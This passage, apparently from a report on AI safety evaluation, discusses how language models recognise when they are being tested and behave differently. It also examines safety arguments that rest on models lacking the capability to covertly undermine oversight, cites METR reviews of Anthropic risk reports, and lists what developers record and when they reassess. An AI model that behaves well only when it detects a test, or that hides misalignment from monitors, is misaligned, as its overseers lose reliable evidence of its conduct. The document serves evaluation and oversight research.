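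A larger model with a weaker signal isn't necessarily easier to fool. The 2026 study also found that what probes detected inside a model could differ from how the model behaved, in ways that varied by model family. A developer may therefore get the wrong value for $r$ by relying only on a probe or by counting only the times a model writes that it is being tested.

The cues that models use to detect a test also seem to change as models get larger. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, studied six models from the Gemma 3, Phi-3 and Llama 3 families. Smaller models relied on the format of the prompt, while larger ones often reasoned about the context. So a developer might make a test convincing to one generation by fixing its format, but the next could still detect it because the situation is implausible. When Singh and Chaudhary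 both removed cues from the prompts and adjusted the models' internal activity, the models' behaviour changed about 71% of the time across 200 prompts that had strongly suggested a test, more than with either change alone.

These are open models from 2024 and 2025, much weaker than the ones laboratories now test, so none of the studies gives a value of $r$ for a current leading model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Models can also mistake a real situation for a test, as the Claude models did when they took real organisations' systems for part of an exercise. For now, it is sensible to report results separately for runs in which the model shows no sign of recognising the test, compare them with behaviour in ordinary use, and investigate any sudden improvement in test scores.

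### Safety that rests on limited ability

An AI may be safe because it isn't trying to do harm, because safeguards would stop it, or because it isn't capable enough to succeed. Test results alone often don't show which reason applies, and a better world model can make the AI capable of causing harm without anyone noticing.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.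 Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

Anthropic first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. This limited ability makes a successful attack unlikely. It also gives Anthropic a reason to trust its other evidence, much of which is that nobody has seen severe misalignment. The lack of sightings would be much weaker evidence if a model could have hidden its misalignment.

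Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned before any testing. If tests would expose a misaligned model 95% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.6%. If a misaligned model would also have a 1% chance of causing catastrophic harm, the overall risk is about 0.006%. Now suppose a more capable model has the same safeguards and the same clean result, but if it were misaligned, tests would expose it only 20% of the time and it would have a 20% chance of causing catastrophic harm. The chance of misalignment is still about 8% after testing, and the overall risk is about 1.6%, roughly 300 times higher.

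A conclusion based on a model's limited ability therefore needs an expiry condition. Anthropic set a precedent when it extended its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to later models only within a stated scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A date alone is a poor condition because a capable model can arrive before it. A measured level of ability is better, as long as the tests can still measure it.

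It is becoming difficult to argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability. Such an argument needs an upper limit on what the model can do, and a test provides one only if the model fails. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not use the 38 tasks to set an upper limit. If the model had failed them all, METR could have been 95% confident that its success rate on such tasks was below about 8%. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgement partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

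In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. That month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A threshold should therefore leave room for measurement error. If an argument fails once a model succeeds at 5% of certain tasks, and the best estimate of its success rate is 3% but the true rate might be as high as 6%, the argument can no longer be relied on.

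The margin also has to cover the next model. Suppose the odds of success have tripled with each generation and the current rate is 1%. The next two models would reach about 3% and 8%, so on this trend the argument holds for one more generation. Anthropic warns that capabilities might change suddenly with scale, so developers should test the next model before they give it the same access, even if they expect it to pass based on the trend.

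### What to record and when to test again

For each mechanism, developers should record:

- the exact formula, weights and thresholds, and which model supplies the inputs
- how accurate those inputs are in the cases the mechanism is meant to catch, as well as on average
- harm and usefulness with and without the mechanism, and the number of runs behind each figure
- how often the model seemed to recognise the test, how they measured this, and the results when it didn't
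- anything the safety argument assumes the model can't do, with the evidence for an upper limit and the remaining margin.

They should make a new assessment when:

- they retrain or replace the agent, or any model that supplies the mechanism's inputs
- the agent gets new tools, permissions, information or time to think
- a measured ability comes within its margin of error of the agreed limit, or the model passes so many tests that they no longer set a limit
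- recognition of tests rises, or harm in tests falls without an explanation
- an incident contradicts an assumption in the safety argument
- the agreed expiry date arrives, even if nothing else seems to have changed.
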